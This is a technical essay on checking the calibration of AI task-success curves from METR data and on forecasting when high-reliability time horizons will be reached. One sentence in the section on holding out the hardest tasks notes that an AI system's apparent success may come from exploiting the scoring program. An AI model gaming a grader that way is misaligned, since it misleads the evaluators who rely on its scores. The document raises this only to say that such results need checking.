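*Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes ten equal-width bins as a common choice. The last bin runs from 90% to 100%, so it includes predictions of both 91% and 99.9%, although the first implies 90 times as many failures as the second.

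Suppose the last bin contains 500 attempts with a prediction of 91% and 500 with a prediction of 99.9%. The system fails 40 attempts in the first group and 5 in the second. The average prediction is 95.45% and the observed success rate is 95.5%, so the bin's point lies almost exactly on the diagonal. But the curve predicted half a failure in the second group, a tenth of the number observed. If 99.9% were right and the attempts were independent, five or more failures would occur in about one in 6,000 such tests.

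Some analysts plot each bin at its midpoint, which creates a further error. If every prediction in the last bin were 99.9% and correct, the point would appear at 95% on the horizontal axis, and the predictions would look too low.

The diagram also depends on the number of bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got three very different diagrams. Using bins with equal numbers of attempts helps somewhat. Ten such bins would hold about 23 of METR's 228 tasks each, so for a strong system the 66 single-step tasks would fill almost three bins. But Dimitriadis and colleagues found that these bins are often unstable too, typically because many cases share the same prediction and a bin edge falls among them. Success curves produce many such ties, since every attempt at a task gets the same prediction.

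### Counting failures in log-odds bins

Bins of equal width in log-odds divide predictions near 0% and 100% more finely than bins of equal width in probability. Edges at 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50%, 90%, 99% and 99.9% make each bin about 2.3 units wide. In each bin above 50%, the analyst compares the observed number of failures with the expected number, which is the sum of 1 − p over the attempts, where p is the predicted probability of success. Below 50%, the analyst compares successes instead, using the sum of p.

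Meteorologists use the same ratio for extreme weather. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) compares how often extremes happened with how often the forecasts implied they would, because forecasts that are well calibrated overall can still be badly calibrated for extremes.

For the two groups above, the counts are:

| Prediction | Expected failures | Observed failures | Miscalibration in squared error | Miscalibration in log loss |
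|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 45 | 40 | 0.00010 | 0.0006 |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 5 | 0.00008 | 0.0141 |

The last two columns show how much the average loss would fall if the analyst replaced each prediction with its group's observed rate. The 91% group is slightly worse calibrated under squared error, but the 99.9% group is about 22 times worse under log loss.

Small counts leave the ratio of observed to expected failures imprecise. With five failures observed and 0.5 expected, the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from about 3 to 23. The simplest 95% interval for a success rate, the Wald interval, is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N), where p̂ is the observed rate and N the number of attempts. It is useless when a system never fails, because its width is zero at p̂ = 1. Nguyen and Fithian use it in their plots of fitted curves against observed rates, so a perfect score on a few short tasks appears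 there without any uncertainty.

### Regressing outcomes on predicted log-odds

David Cox proposed a check in 1958 that needs no bins. The analyst fits a logistic regression to the outcomes, using the predicted log-odds as the only input:

ln(q/(1 − q)) = a + b ln(p/(1 − p)).

Here p is the curve's prediction and q is the corrected probability. A calibrated curve has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A negative intercept means the predictions are generally too high, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019, *Calibration*). With a = 0 and b = 0.75, a prediction of 99.9% becomes 99.4%, and 99% becomes 96.9%.

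For a single system with a logistic success curve, the predicted log-odds are β(ln h − ln t), so this regression refits the curve to new data, and the refitted curve has slope bβ. For the ten-hour system with β = 0.8, a calibration slope of 0.75 lowers the curve's slope to 0.6 and its 99% horizon from 1.9 minutes to 17 seconds. The test needs new data because an unweighted maximum-likelihood fit always gives a = 0 and b = 1 on its own data.

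Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease with a slope this low. Researchers built it with data from 18 centres and then tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, where the slope was 0.63. Measurement error that differs between settings can cause poor calibration, so a company that estimates its task lengths less accurately than METR does should expect a calibration slope below 1.

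A good intercept and slope are still weak evidence that a model is well calibrated at very low and very high probabilities. A model can have a = 0 and b = 1 while being overconfident at both ends and underconfident in between, according to *COX calibration analysis*, a page in the documentation for the calibration software calzone. An analyst can repeat the regression using only predictions above 95%, but this leaves few failures. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 events and 200 non-events for a precise calibration curve. At a 99% success rate, it takes about 20,000 attempts to get 200 failures. METR's newer public release contains 24,008 attempts across all systems and tasks.

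### Isotonic reliability curves

Dimitriadis and colleagues determine the bins from the data. They apply isotonic regression to the observed success rates, merging neighbouring groups until the rates never fall as the predictions rise. Each merged group is a bin, so two analysts with the same data always get the same diagram.

The method uses only the order of the predictions. For one AI system, that is the order of the tasks from longest to shortest, so the result is the isotonic success curve described earlier, plotted against the predictions instead of human time. It has the same weakness at the easy end, where a single failure can change the last step. Pooling several systems gives more data, but their errors can cancel out. If one system fails twice as often as predicted and another never fails, the pooled diagram may look perfect.

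Dimitriadis and colleagues add consistency bands to show how much a diagram could vary by chance. They simulate outcomes many times as if every predicted probability were right, and redraw the diagram each time. METR's single-step tasks provide 396 attempts. If the predicted success rate for each were 99.9%, a 90% band would cover zero to two failures. A system that really failed at five times the predicted rate would still fall inside that band 68% of the time. The bands also assume that attempts are independent, or at least interchangeable, and repeated attempts at the same task generally are not.

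### When one task causes all the failures

Suppose a system makes eight attempts at each of 250 tasks, and the curve predicts a 99.9% success rate on every task. The curve then predicts two failures in 2,000 attempts, but the system fails eight times. If the curve is right and the attempts are independent, the chance of eight or more failures is about 0.1%. With independent attempts, eight failures are therefore strong evidence against the curve.

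If attempts at the same task always have the same outcome, each task produces eight failures with probability 0.001 and none otherwise. The chance that at least one of the 250 tasks fails every time is then 1 − 0.999^250, or about 22%, so the same eight failures are no longer surprising.

METR's data lie between these extremes, since repeated attempts agree more often than independent ones would, but not always. With the correlation of 0.1 that METR assumed in its beta-binomial fit, the chance of eight or more failures is about 1.2%. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on 396 tasks, three times each under two software set-ups, and found systematic violations of independence. They also cite results for GPT-4o on the retail tasks of another benchmark, τ-bench, where it succeeded 61% of the time on a single attempt and 25% of the time on eight attempts in a row.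 If the attempts were independent, all eight would succeed only 2% of the time.

A standard formula gives the number of independent attempts that n tasks with m attempts each are worth:

nm/(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. For the 2,000 attempts above, this is about 1,180 if ρ is 0.1 and 250 if ρ is 1. Even unlimited attempts at these 250 tasks would be worth no more than 2,500 independent ones if ρ is 0.1. Adding tasks has no such limit.

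Analysts should therefore report how many tasks had failures as well as how many attempts failed. If the tasks are unrelated, eight failures on eight different tasks would be strong evidence against a predicted success rate of 99.9%, however closely attempts at the same task agree. Eight failures on one task may only mean that its scoring program is broken, so someone should read the records before concluding that the curve is wrong. Tasks in the same family can also fail together, so Nguyen and Fithian base the confidence intervals for their score comparisons on the 79 families.

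Faults shared by attempts that METR launched in the same batch may explain part of the agreement, but METR's public data give little evidence either way. Zhao's test for such faults detected a simulated extra correlation of 0.1 within batches only 5% to 13% of the time.

### How many tasks a check needs

To rule out a success rate below 99% at the 95% level, a system needs 299 successes in a row. Each failure raises the number of independent attempts required:

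| Failures | Attempts needed to show at least 99% | Attempts needed to show at least 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,300 |

A good system can easily fail such a test. If its true success rate is 99.5%, it completes 299 attempts without a failure only 22% of the time. To confirm a 99% success rate for a system like this, an evaluator needs a much larger sample than the minimum.

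The numbers apply to attempts at unrelated tasks. If a system passed all 396 attempts at METR's single-step tasks and the attempts were independent, the lower limit on its success rate would be 99.2%. If attempts at the same task always had the same result, the sample would be equivalent to only 66 independent attempts, and the lower limit would be 95.6%.

Distinguishing two curves takes even more data. Hamilton estimated that separating the logistic and Weibull curves at very high success rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Hamilton's example gives both curves a failure rate of 0.01%, which must be a mistake, because no amount of data could tell equal rates apart. The estimate is about right if the Weibull failure rate is instead 0.04% to 0.055%. This assumes a test that wrongly rejects the logistic curve at most 5% of the time and detects the Weibull curve 80% of the time.

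But an evaluator can test the curves on longer tasks, where failures are more common. For the ten-hour system with β = 0.8, the logistic curve predicts a 0.01% failure rate only on tasks that take a person about a third of a second. On two-minute tasks, it predicts 1.0% failures, and the Weibull curve with k = 0.6 predicts 2.2%. An evaluator could distinguish these rates with the same error probabilities by using about 700 unrelated tasks, each attempted once. One person could complete them all in about 23 hours, but building them and keeping scoring errors far below 1% would take much longer.

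Even then, the test would measure the failure rate only for two-minute tasks. A logistic curve with a slope of 0.66 also predicts 2.2% at that length, so an evaluator needs tasks of several lengths to identify the curve's shape.

At the hard end, far fewer tasks would be enough. On 300-hour tasks, the logistic curve predicts 6% success and the Weibull curve 0.5%, so if an AI failed all 47 tasks in a sample, the result would count against the logistic curve at the 5% level. But timing one person on each task would take about seven years of full-time work.

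### Holding out the easiest and hardest tasks

A good average score on held-out data does not show that a curve extrapolates well. The four models of horizon growth in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* have nearly identical calibration and squared error, yet two of them put the same future milestone two and a half years apart. A test of extrapolation has to hide results from the region that the curve will later have to predict:

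| What the analyst holds out | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| Random attempts | Prediction of new attempts at known tasks |
| Random tasks | Prediction of new tasks, possibly with near-copies in the fitting data |
| Whole task families | Prediction of new kinds of tasks of familiar lengths |
| A whole benchmark | Transfer to a different collection of tasks |
| All the shortest or all the longest tasks | Extrapolation to untested lengths |

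*Agent psychometrics* (2026), which predicts the results of coding agents, includes several of these designs. One test holds out random tasks, and another fits a model to three benchmarks and predicts results on a fourth. But the paper scores its predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so doubling every predicted log-odds would not change it.

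Van Calster and colleagues give an example of why AUC is a poor guide to calibration. Two British models of heart disease risk had AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776, but the first was well calibrated and the second overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, the first would select 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment and the second would select 206.

METR and Nguyen and Fithian both held out task families, which tests prediction at lengths the fit has already covered. METR's public data would also allow a test by length. To test the easy end, an analyst could proceed as follows:

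1. Remove all tasks shorter than a cut-off, for every AI system. Otherwise a shared slope or spline could learn about short tasks from the other systems.
2. Fit each candidate curve to the remaining tasks.
3. Predict the number of failures on the removed tasks, in log-odds bins, and compare it with the observed number. Resample whole families to estimate the uncertainty.
4. Repeat with cut-offs of 1, 5, 15 and 60 minutes to see how the error grows with distance from the data.

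With a one-minute cut-off, the analyst would predict the single-step tasks mostly from tasks longer than four minutes. This test is demanding, but its result would be hard to interpret because the single-step tasks are a different kind of work and METR timed people on them differently. A bad prediction would not necessarily mean that the curve has the wrong shape. A 15-minute cut-off partly avoids this problem because it also removes longer tasks. On tasks of 4 to 15 minutes, the ten-hour system should fail between 2% and 5% of attempts, which is often enough for the analyst to count the failures.

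The single-step tasks alone would not be enough to show whether the logistic or the Weibull curve is more accurate. If they typically take five seconds, the logistic curve predicts about 0.3 failures in 396 attempts for the ten-hour system, and the Weibull curve predicts about 1.3. Testing ten systems of this strength would raise the totals to about 3 and 13, but all ten would attempt the same 66 tasks, so one broken task could add 60 failures. METR has observed that AI systems occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them, more often than its logistic curves predict, so the test would probably produce evidence against the logistic curve in at least some cases.

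For the hard end, the analyst would instead remove the longest tasks and predict the number of successes on them. Older, weaker systems are the most useful because their success rates on existing long tasks should be very low. Suppose a system with a 50% horizon of five minutes and β = 0.8 makes six attempts at each of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The logistic curve predicts between two and five successes in these 186 attempts, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 predicts fewer than 0.01. Even one or two genuine successes would be strong evidence against that Weibull curve.

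Reviewers would have to check each success, because a system may have exploited the scoring program or the task may be much shorter than its rating. A straight line in log-odds also fits worst for systems with horizons of a few minutes, and these systems may fail differently from current ones. A curve that predicts these systems' rare successes well would deserve more trust, but it could still be wrong about a current system's chances on a 1,000-hour task.

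METR's two public releases cannot serve as independent fitting and test data because Zhao found that they share 155 tasks and 1,707 attempts. For systems with results on both, an analyst could still fit curves to the older release and test them on the 73 tasks that appear only in the newer one.

### The forecaster's dilemma

When failures are rare, scoring curves only on the failures can make the wrong curve look better. Suppose a system succeeds in 99.9% of its attempts at easy tasks, and one curve correctly predicts 99.9% while another predicts 90%. On the failures alone, the correct curve has a log loss of 6.9 per attempt and the other has 2.3. Over all attempts, the expected loss is 0.008 for the correct curve and 0.108 for the other.

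*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named this problem and demonstrated it with a simulation. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part and noise. One forecaster knew the predictable part, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to each of that forecaster's forecasts. Over 10,000 cases, the first forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. Among the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 compared with 2.12. The reversal disappeared when the noise was small enough. Failures on near-certain tasks are mostly noise relative to a success curve's predictions, so judging the curve by those failures alone can easily lead to the same mistake.

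Giving failures extra weight has a milder version of the same effect. If the true failure rate is f and the analyst counts each failure w times, the predicted failure rate with the best expected log loss is

wf/(wf + 1 − f).

If an outcome has a true rate of 1% and counts ten times as much as the alternative in scoring, the prediction that scores best is 9.2%. Someone who studies only the hard tasks that a system unexpectedly completed will favour whichever curve most overstates its abilities.

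Lerch and colleagues recommend selecting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. An analyst can safely check all attempts with predictions above 99%, including the successes. Two curves will disagree about which attempts belong in that group, so an analyst comparing them can select by human time instead, since it is known before the attempt.

Proper scores that emphasize a chosen range also avoid the dilemma, and in the simulation they again ranked the correct forecasts first. But they did not generally make the better forecast easier to detect. When Lerch and colleagues ran tests with the true distribution as one of the two candidates, ordinary log loss over all cases was competitive, and for the most extreme ranges it was much more likely to identify the true distribution. The classical theory of hypothesis tests explains this, because the most powerful test between two fully specified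 distributions uses the ratio of their likelihoods over all the data. However, neither of two success curves is likely to be exactly right, so one may have the better log loss because it fits better in the middle. An analyst interested in 99% horizons should therefore also compare the curves on short tasks alone.

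## Forecasting when high-reliability horizons will be reached

One can forecast when AI systems will complete day-long tasks 99% of the time by extending the trend in 50% horizons and adding a delay, since nobody has a series of measured 99% horizons to extrapolate. The delay depends on how fast horizons grow and how far the 99% horizon lies below the 50% horizon. That gap depends on the shape of the success curve, so uncertainty about the shape makes the forecast date less certain.

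### The lag formula

Suppose the 50% horizon doubles every D months and the p-horizon is always the same fraction of it. When the 50% horizon reaches a given length, the p-horizon is still shorter by a factor of t_50/t_p, so it reaches that length later by

lag = D × log₂(t_50/t_p).

On a logistic curve, the number of doublings is log₂(p/(1 − p))/β. On the exponential curve it is −log₂(−log₂ p), and the Weibull curve divides that by k. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. This gives the following lags:

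| Success rate | Exponential | Logistic, β = 0.8 | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 doublings, 7 months | 2.5 doublings, 11 months | 2.7 doublings, 12 months |
| 90% | 2.7 doublings, 12 months | 4.0 doublings, 17 months | 4.5 doublings, 19 months |
| 99% | 6.1 doublings, 26 months | 8.3 doublings, 36 months | 10.2 doublings, 44 months |
| 99.9% | 9.4 doublings, 41 months | 12.5 doublings, 54 months | 15.7 doublings, 68 months |

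When the 99% horizon reaches ten hours, the 50% horizon would be 690 hours on the exponential curve, 3,120 hours on the logistic and 11,600 hours on the Weibull. These horizons range from four months to almost six years of full-time work, so all three forecasts rely on the trend continuing far beyond any task in METR's suite.

In 2025, Ord published the first estimates of how far higher-reliability horizons lag behind the 50% horizon, assuming a constant hazard and a doubling time of seven months. The 80% horizon would reach any given length about one year after the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon after two years, the 99% horizon after four and the 99.9% horizon after six. Each further nine of reliability would take another two years. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, the same curve gives lags of 7, 12, 26 and 41 months, plus 14 months for each further nine. But Ord has since given up the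 constant hazard. With the 4.3-month doubling time and a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, the 99% lag is 44 months. This is close to the 43 months that Ord's original assumptions give (four years above, rounded), because the shallower curve lengthens the lag by almost as much as the faster doubling shortens it.

The lag between the 50% and 99% horizons depends as much on the doubling time as on the choice of curve. In its 1.1 release, METR found that 50% horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At these rates, the logistic curve implies that the 99% horizon would reach a given task length 4.5, 3 or 2 years after the 50% horizon does.

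### Does the curve keep its shape?

The formula assumes that t_50/t_p stays constant as systems improve. The main evidence is that METR's 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same rate, and that a slope shared by all systems predicted held-out results better than separate slopes did. Ord's constant-hazard model would also explain the matching growth rates, because halving the hazard doubles every horizon.

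However, the match between the 50% and 80% trends is a weak test of the 99% trend. On a logistic curve, the 99% horizon is always 3.3 times as many doublings from the 50% horizon as the 80% horizon is. If the slope rose from 0.8 to 1, the 80% gap would shrink by only half a doubling, while the 99% gap would shrink by 1.7 doublings, or about seven months. Over the six years that Kwa and colleagues studied, half a doubling would change the 80% doubling time by about 5%. That is well within their confidence interval for the 50% doubling time, which is about 19% either way, although some of that error would affect both series equally.

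Individual systems vary much more than the average trend. In the comments on *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a LessWrong post from before METR's March 2026 correction, one reader listed the ratio of the 50% to the 80% horizon for a dozen OpenAI models. The ratios ranged from 3.5 to 6.8 with no obvious trend, while Claude Opus 4.5's was 10.6. The poster objected that these figures were imprecise and reported that METR's own slopes for OpenAI models had become significantly shallower over time (p ≈ 0.04). If that trend is real, the lag at 99% is growing.

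Newer results don't settle the question. Claude Opus 4.6 has a ratio of about 10 between its 50% and 80% horizons, which implies a 99% lag of 48 months at the 4.3-month doubling time. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) gives METR's figures for a model released in April 2026 as 17.4 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%. That ratio is 5.6, which implies a slope of 0.8 and a lag of 35 months, but it is uncertain because 17.4 hours is above METR's limit for reliable measurement. Taking the curve's shape from one of these systems instead of the other would move the 99% date by about a year.

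The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes does not change the lag in their first model if ability rises steadily. In that model, a system's 50% horizon reaches a given length when its ability equals the difficulty at that length, and its p-horizon reaches the same length when its ability is higher by ln(p/(1 − p)). At a steady rate of improvement, gaining that extra ability takes the same time at every length, whether or not difficulty is linear in log time.

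The flat stretch distorts the doubling time because horizons grow unusually fast while systems are crossing it. METR's 1.1 estimates put the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes, so a trend that starts with them includes about three of these unusually fast doublings. Comparing later systems avoids this problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes nine months later, which implies a doubling time of 3.7 months. Two systems are too few to establish a trend, but the estimate suggests that recent growth was fast even without the flat stretch.

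A ceiling on the success rate is a more serious problem for the formula. With β = 0.8, a ceiling of 99.5% lengthens the 99% lag from 36 months to 41, and a ceiling of 99% makes it infinite. A system can learn to complete longer tasks without making fewer random errors on trivial ones, and if broken tasks cause the ceiling, improving the system won't raise it. There is no published series of horizons at success rates above 80% that could show whether ceilings rise as systems improve.

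### Moss's trajectories

A constant doubling time is also an assumption. Moss's four models, which fit the data about equally well, differ in how ability depends on a system's release date. Ability rises in a straight line in the linear model, which makes horizons grow exponentially. It accelerates in the quadratic model, can accelerate or slow down in the power-law model, and levels off in the saturating model. Here are the mean dates at which the first three reach a horizon of one month:

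| Trajectory | 50% | 80%, typical | 80%, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | February 2029 | October 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | February 2028 | January 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | April 2028 | June 2029 |

The saturating model almost never reaches one month because its horizons level off before then. METR rejects S-shaped trends because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and because a fit to the early part of such a curve can put the plateau almost anywhere. METR's argument is a good reason to distrust the plateau in Moss's fit, but it doesn't show that growth will continue. METR also found that an exponential trend fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one, which rises to infinity at a finite date. When Moss tried a hyperbolic model, the data had almost no effect on the estimate of that date.

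The choice of trajectory moves the 50% date by 10 months and the marginal 80% date by 21 months. The 80% date moves more because horizons at higher success rates reach a given length later, when the trajectories have had more time to diverge. For a horizon of 125 years, which Moss associates with an automated coder in the AI Futures Project's forecasts, the marginal 80% dates range from December 2030 to August 2034.

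Moss writes that the difference between typical and marginal rates changes the dates by at most about a year. That is roughly true of the quadratic and power-law models, but in the linear model the difference is 20 months. The marginal dates are probably too late, since they imply that the 80% horizon is less than a fiftieth of the 50% horizon. With METR's usual ratio of five or six between the two horizons, the linear model would reach an 80% horizon of one month in mid-2029.

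If growth accelerates, the lag shrinks and the shape of the success curve matters less. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.3 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The 99% lag is then about 20 months for the exponential curve, 25 for the logistic and 28 for the Weibull. The gap between the highest and lowest is 8 months, compared with 18 with a constant doubling time. In Moss's quadratic model, the marginal 80% lag also shrinks, from 14 months at a length of one month to 12 months at 125 years.

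### Published forecasts at 80%

In October 2026, Malo and colleagues extrapolated METR's 80% horizons by extending a straight line through their logarithms. The horizons come from METR's standard logistic fits. A line fitted to systems released since 2023 reaches a work-month (167 hours) in September 2028 and a work-year (2,000 hours) in January 2030. A line fitted to systems released since 2019 reaches the same horizons in August 2030 and August 2032.

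At 50%, the same two fits reach a work-month in September 2027 and November 2028, so the 80% horizon lags the 50% horizon by 12 and 21 months. If the lags stay constant and the curves are logistic, the 99% lag is 3.3 times the 80% lag. The 99% horizon would then reach a work-month in early 2031 on the faster trend and in late 2034 on the slower one.

Malo and colleagues also tested how well such trends predict. They fitted a line to the 50% horizons of leading systems released before February 2025 and compared it with the eight leading systems that followed. All eight were above the line, with a median horizon 3.6 times the prediction. At 4.3 months per doubling, an error of that size equals about eight months of growth.

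Later reports are close to their faster trend, which put a 50% horizon of one work-week in December 2026. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites The Information as reporting that METR's November update found a horizon of about a work-week for recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling time of 3.6 months. If the work-week is a 50% horizon, a logistic curve with β = 0.8 would give a 99% horizon of about eight minutes. At the reported doubling time, the 99% horizon would reach a work-week 30 months after the 50% horizon did.

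*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, assumed faster growth. It also relied on METR's 80% horizons, and therefore on logistic curves, but in its forecast each doubling took less time than the last. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The commenter β-redex replied that the scenario's accelerating line reached four hours at the end of that year, almost ten times as long. The April 2026 model's horizon was 3.1 hours, still below four. At recent growth rates, that put it about five months behind the line, a much smaller gap than the GPT-5 result had suggested.

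A larger objection is that success on METR's tasks may not carry over to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google with METR horizons estimated from the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimated METR horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or a delay of about 22 months. On a logistic curve with β = 0.8, raising the required success rate from 50% to 94% causes the same delay. The delay could be longer, since Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

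Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people matter less. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. This would move the forecast dates by about five months in either direction without changing the lag. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, the doubling time itself could be wrong, but this bias remains untested.

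### The horizon where AI and human curves cross

All these forecasts fix a success rate in advance. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing AI systems with people instead, because people also fail more often on longer tasks. In METR's logistic fit for its human participants, the 50% horizon is 98 minutes and the success rate at 16 hours is 22%. Extrapolating that fit to high success rates gives an 80% horizon of about eight minutes and a 99% horizon of just over a second. Requiring an AI system to reach 99% on day-long tasks is therefore a far higher standard than METR's participants met.

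The post defines a system's horizon as the task length at which its curve crosses the human one. Let h_H and β_H be the human 50% horizon and slope. At the crossing point t* the two log-odds are equal:

β(ln h − ln t*) = β_H(ln h_H − ln t*).

Solving for t* gives

t* = h_H (h/h_H)^(β/(β − β_H)).

If the AI system has the longer 50% horizon and the steeper curve, it is more reliable than people on tasks shorter than t*, where the curves cross, and less reliable on longer ones. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, and its crossing point was about 4.5 hours. Both curves predict a success rate of only about 36% at that length, so the crossing point is of little use to a company that needs high reliability.

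As β approaches β_H, the exponent and the crossing point both grow without limit. The human slope is 0.55 in the units used here. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a slope of 0.84 and crossed the human curve at 440 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had a slope of 0.58 and crossed it at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The post warns against taking that number literally, because small errors in either slope change it enormously and both curves predict almost no successes at such lengths.

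The measure also rewards unreliability on short tasks. Here are the results for four systems with the same 50% horizon as Opus 4.5, which was 289 minutes in the data the post used:

| Slope | 99% horizon | Crossing point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.9 minutes | 18 hours |
| 0.8 | 56 seconds | 52 hours |
| 0.7 | 24 seconds | 254 hours |
| 0.6 | 8 seconds | about 700,000 hours |

Failures on easy tasks flatten a system's curve, which can push its crossing point towards infinity. One commenter suspected that this explained the Opus 4.5 result. The penalty on large slopes, which METR had not yet removed, had a similar effect.

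The crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Most of the difference follows from the formula. With an AI slope of 0.8, the exponent is 3.2, so when the 50% horizon doubles every 6.8 months, the crossing point doubles every 2.1 months even if the slope stays constant.

Under the post's exponential trend, the crossing point reaches one month in December 2026 and the 50% horizon does so in November 2030. The post appears to count a month as 720 hours, more than four times the 167 hours that Malo and colleagues use. It also fits a hyperbolic trend, in which AI systems overtake people at every task length on a particular date. In a comparison that penalizes extra parameters, the hyperbola received 99% of the weight for the crossing point but 45% for the 50% horizon. The author cautions that these weights depend heavily on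 which systems the fit includes. Extending the noisy trend in slopes instead gives a date around 2029.

METR's participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks, so the post also tries stronger human baselines. They have flatter curves but the same success rate on one-minute tasks:

| Human success rate at 16 hours | AI systems overtake people at every length |
|---|---|
| 22% (METR's fit) | September 2026 |
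| 50% | December 2026 |
| 80% | April 2027 |

The dates move by only a few months, but the estimates for individual systems change much more. With the 50% baseline, the crossing point for Opus 4.5 drops from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes, slightly below the 39.4 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Better-paid participants would probably make fewer mistakes on short tasks, which would lower both figures further.

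The hyperbolic dates hold only if AI slopes keep moving towards the human slope, and the April 2026 model's slope moved away from it. That model has a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours and a slope of 0.8, so its curve crosses METR's original human curve at about 3,000 hours. The estimated crossing point for Opus 4.5 is more than two million times longer, although its 50% horizon is less than a third as long.
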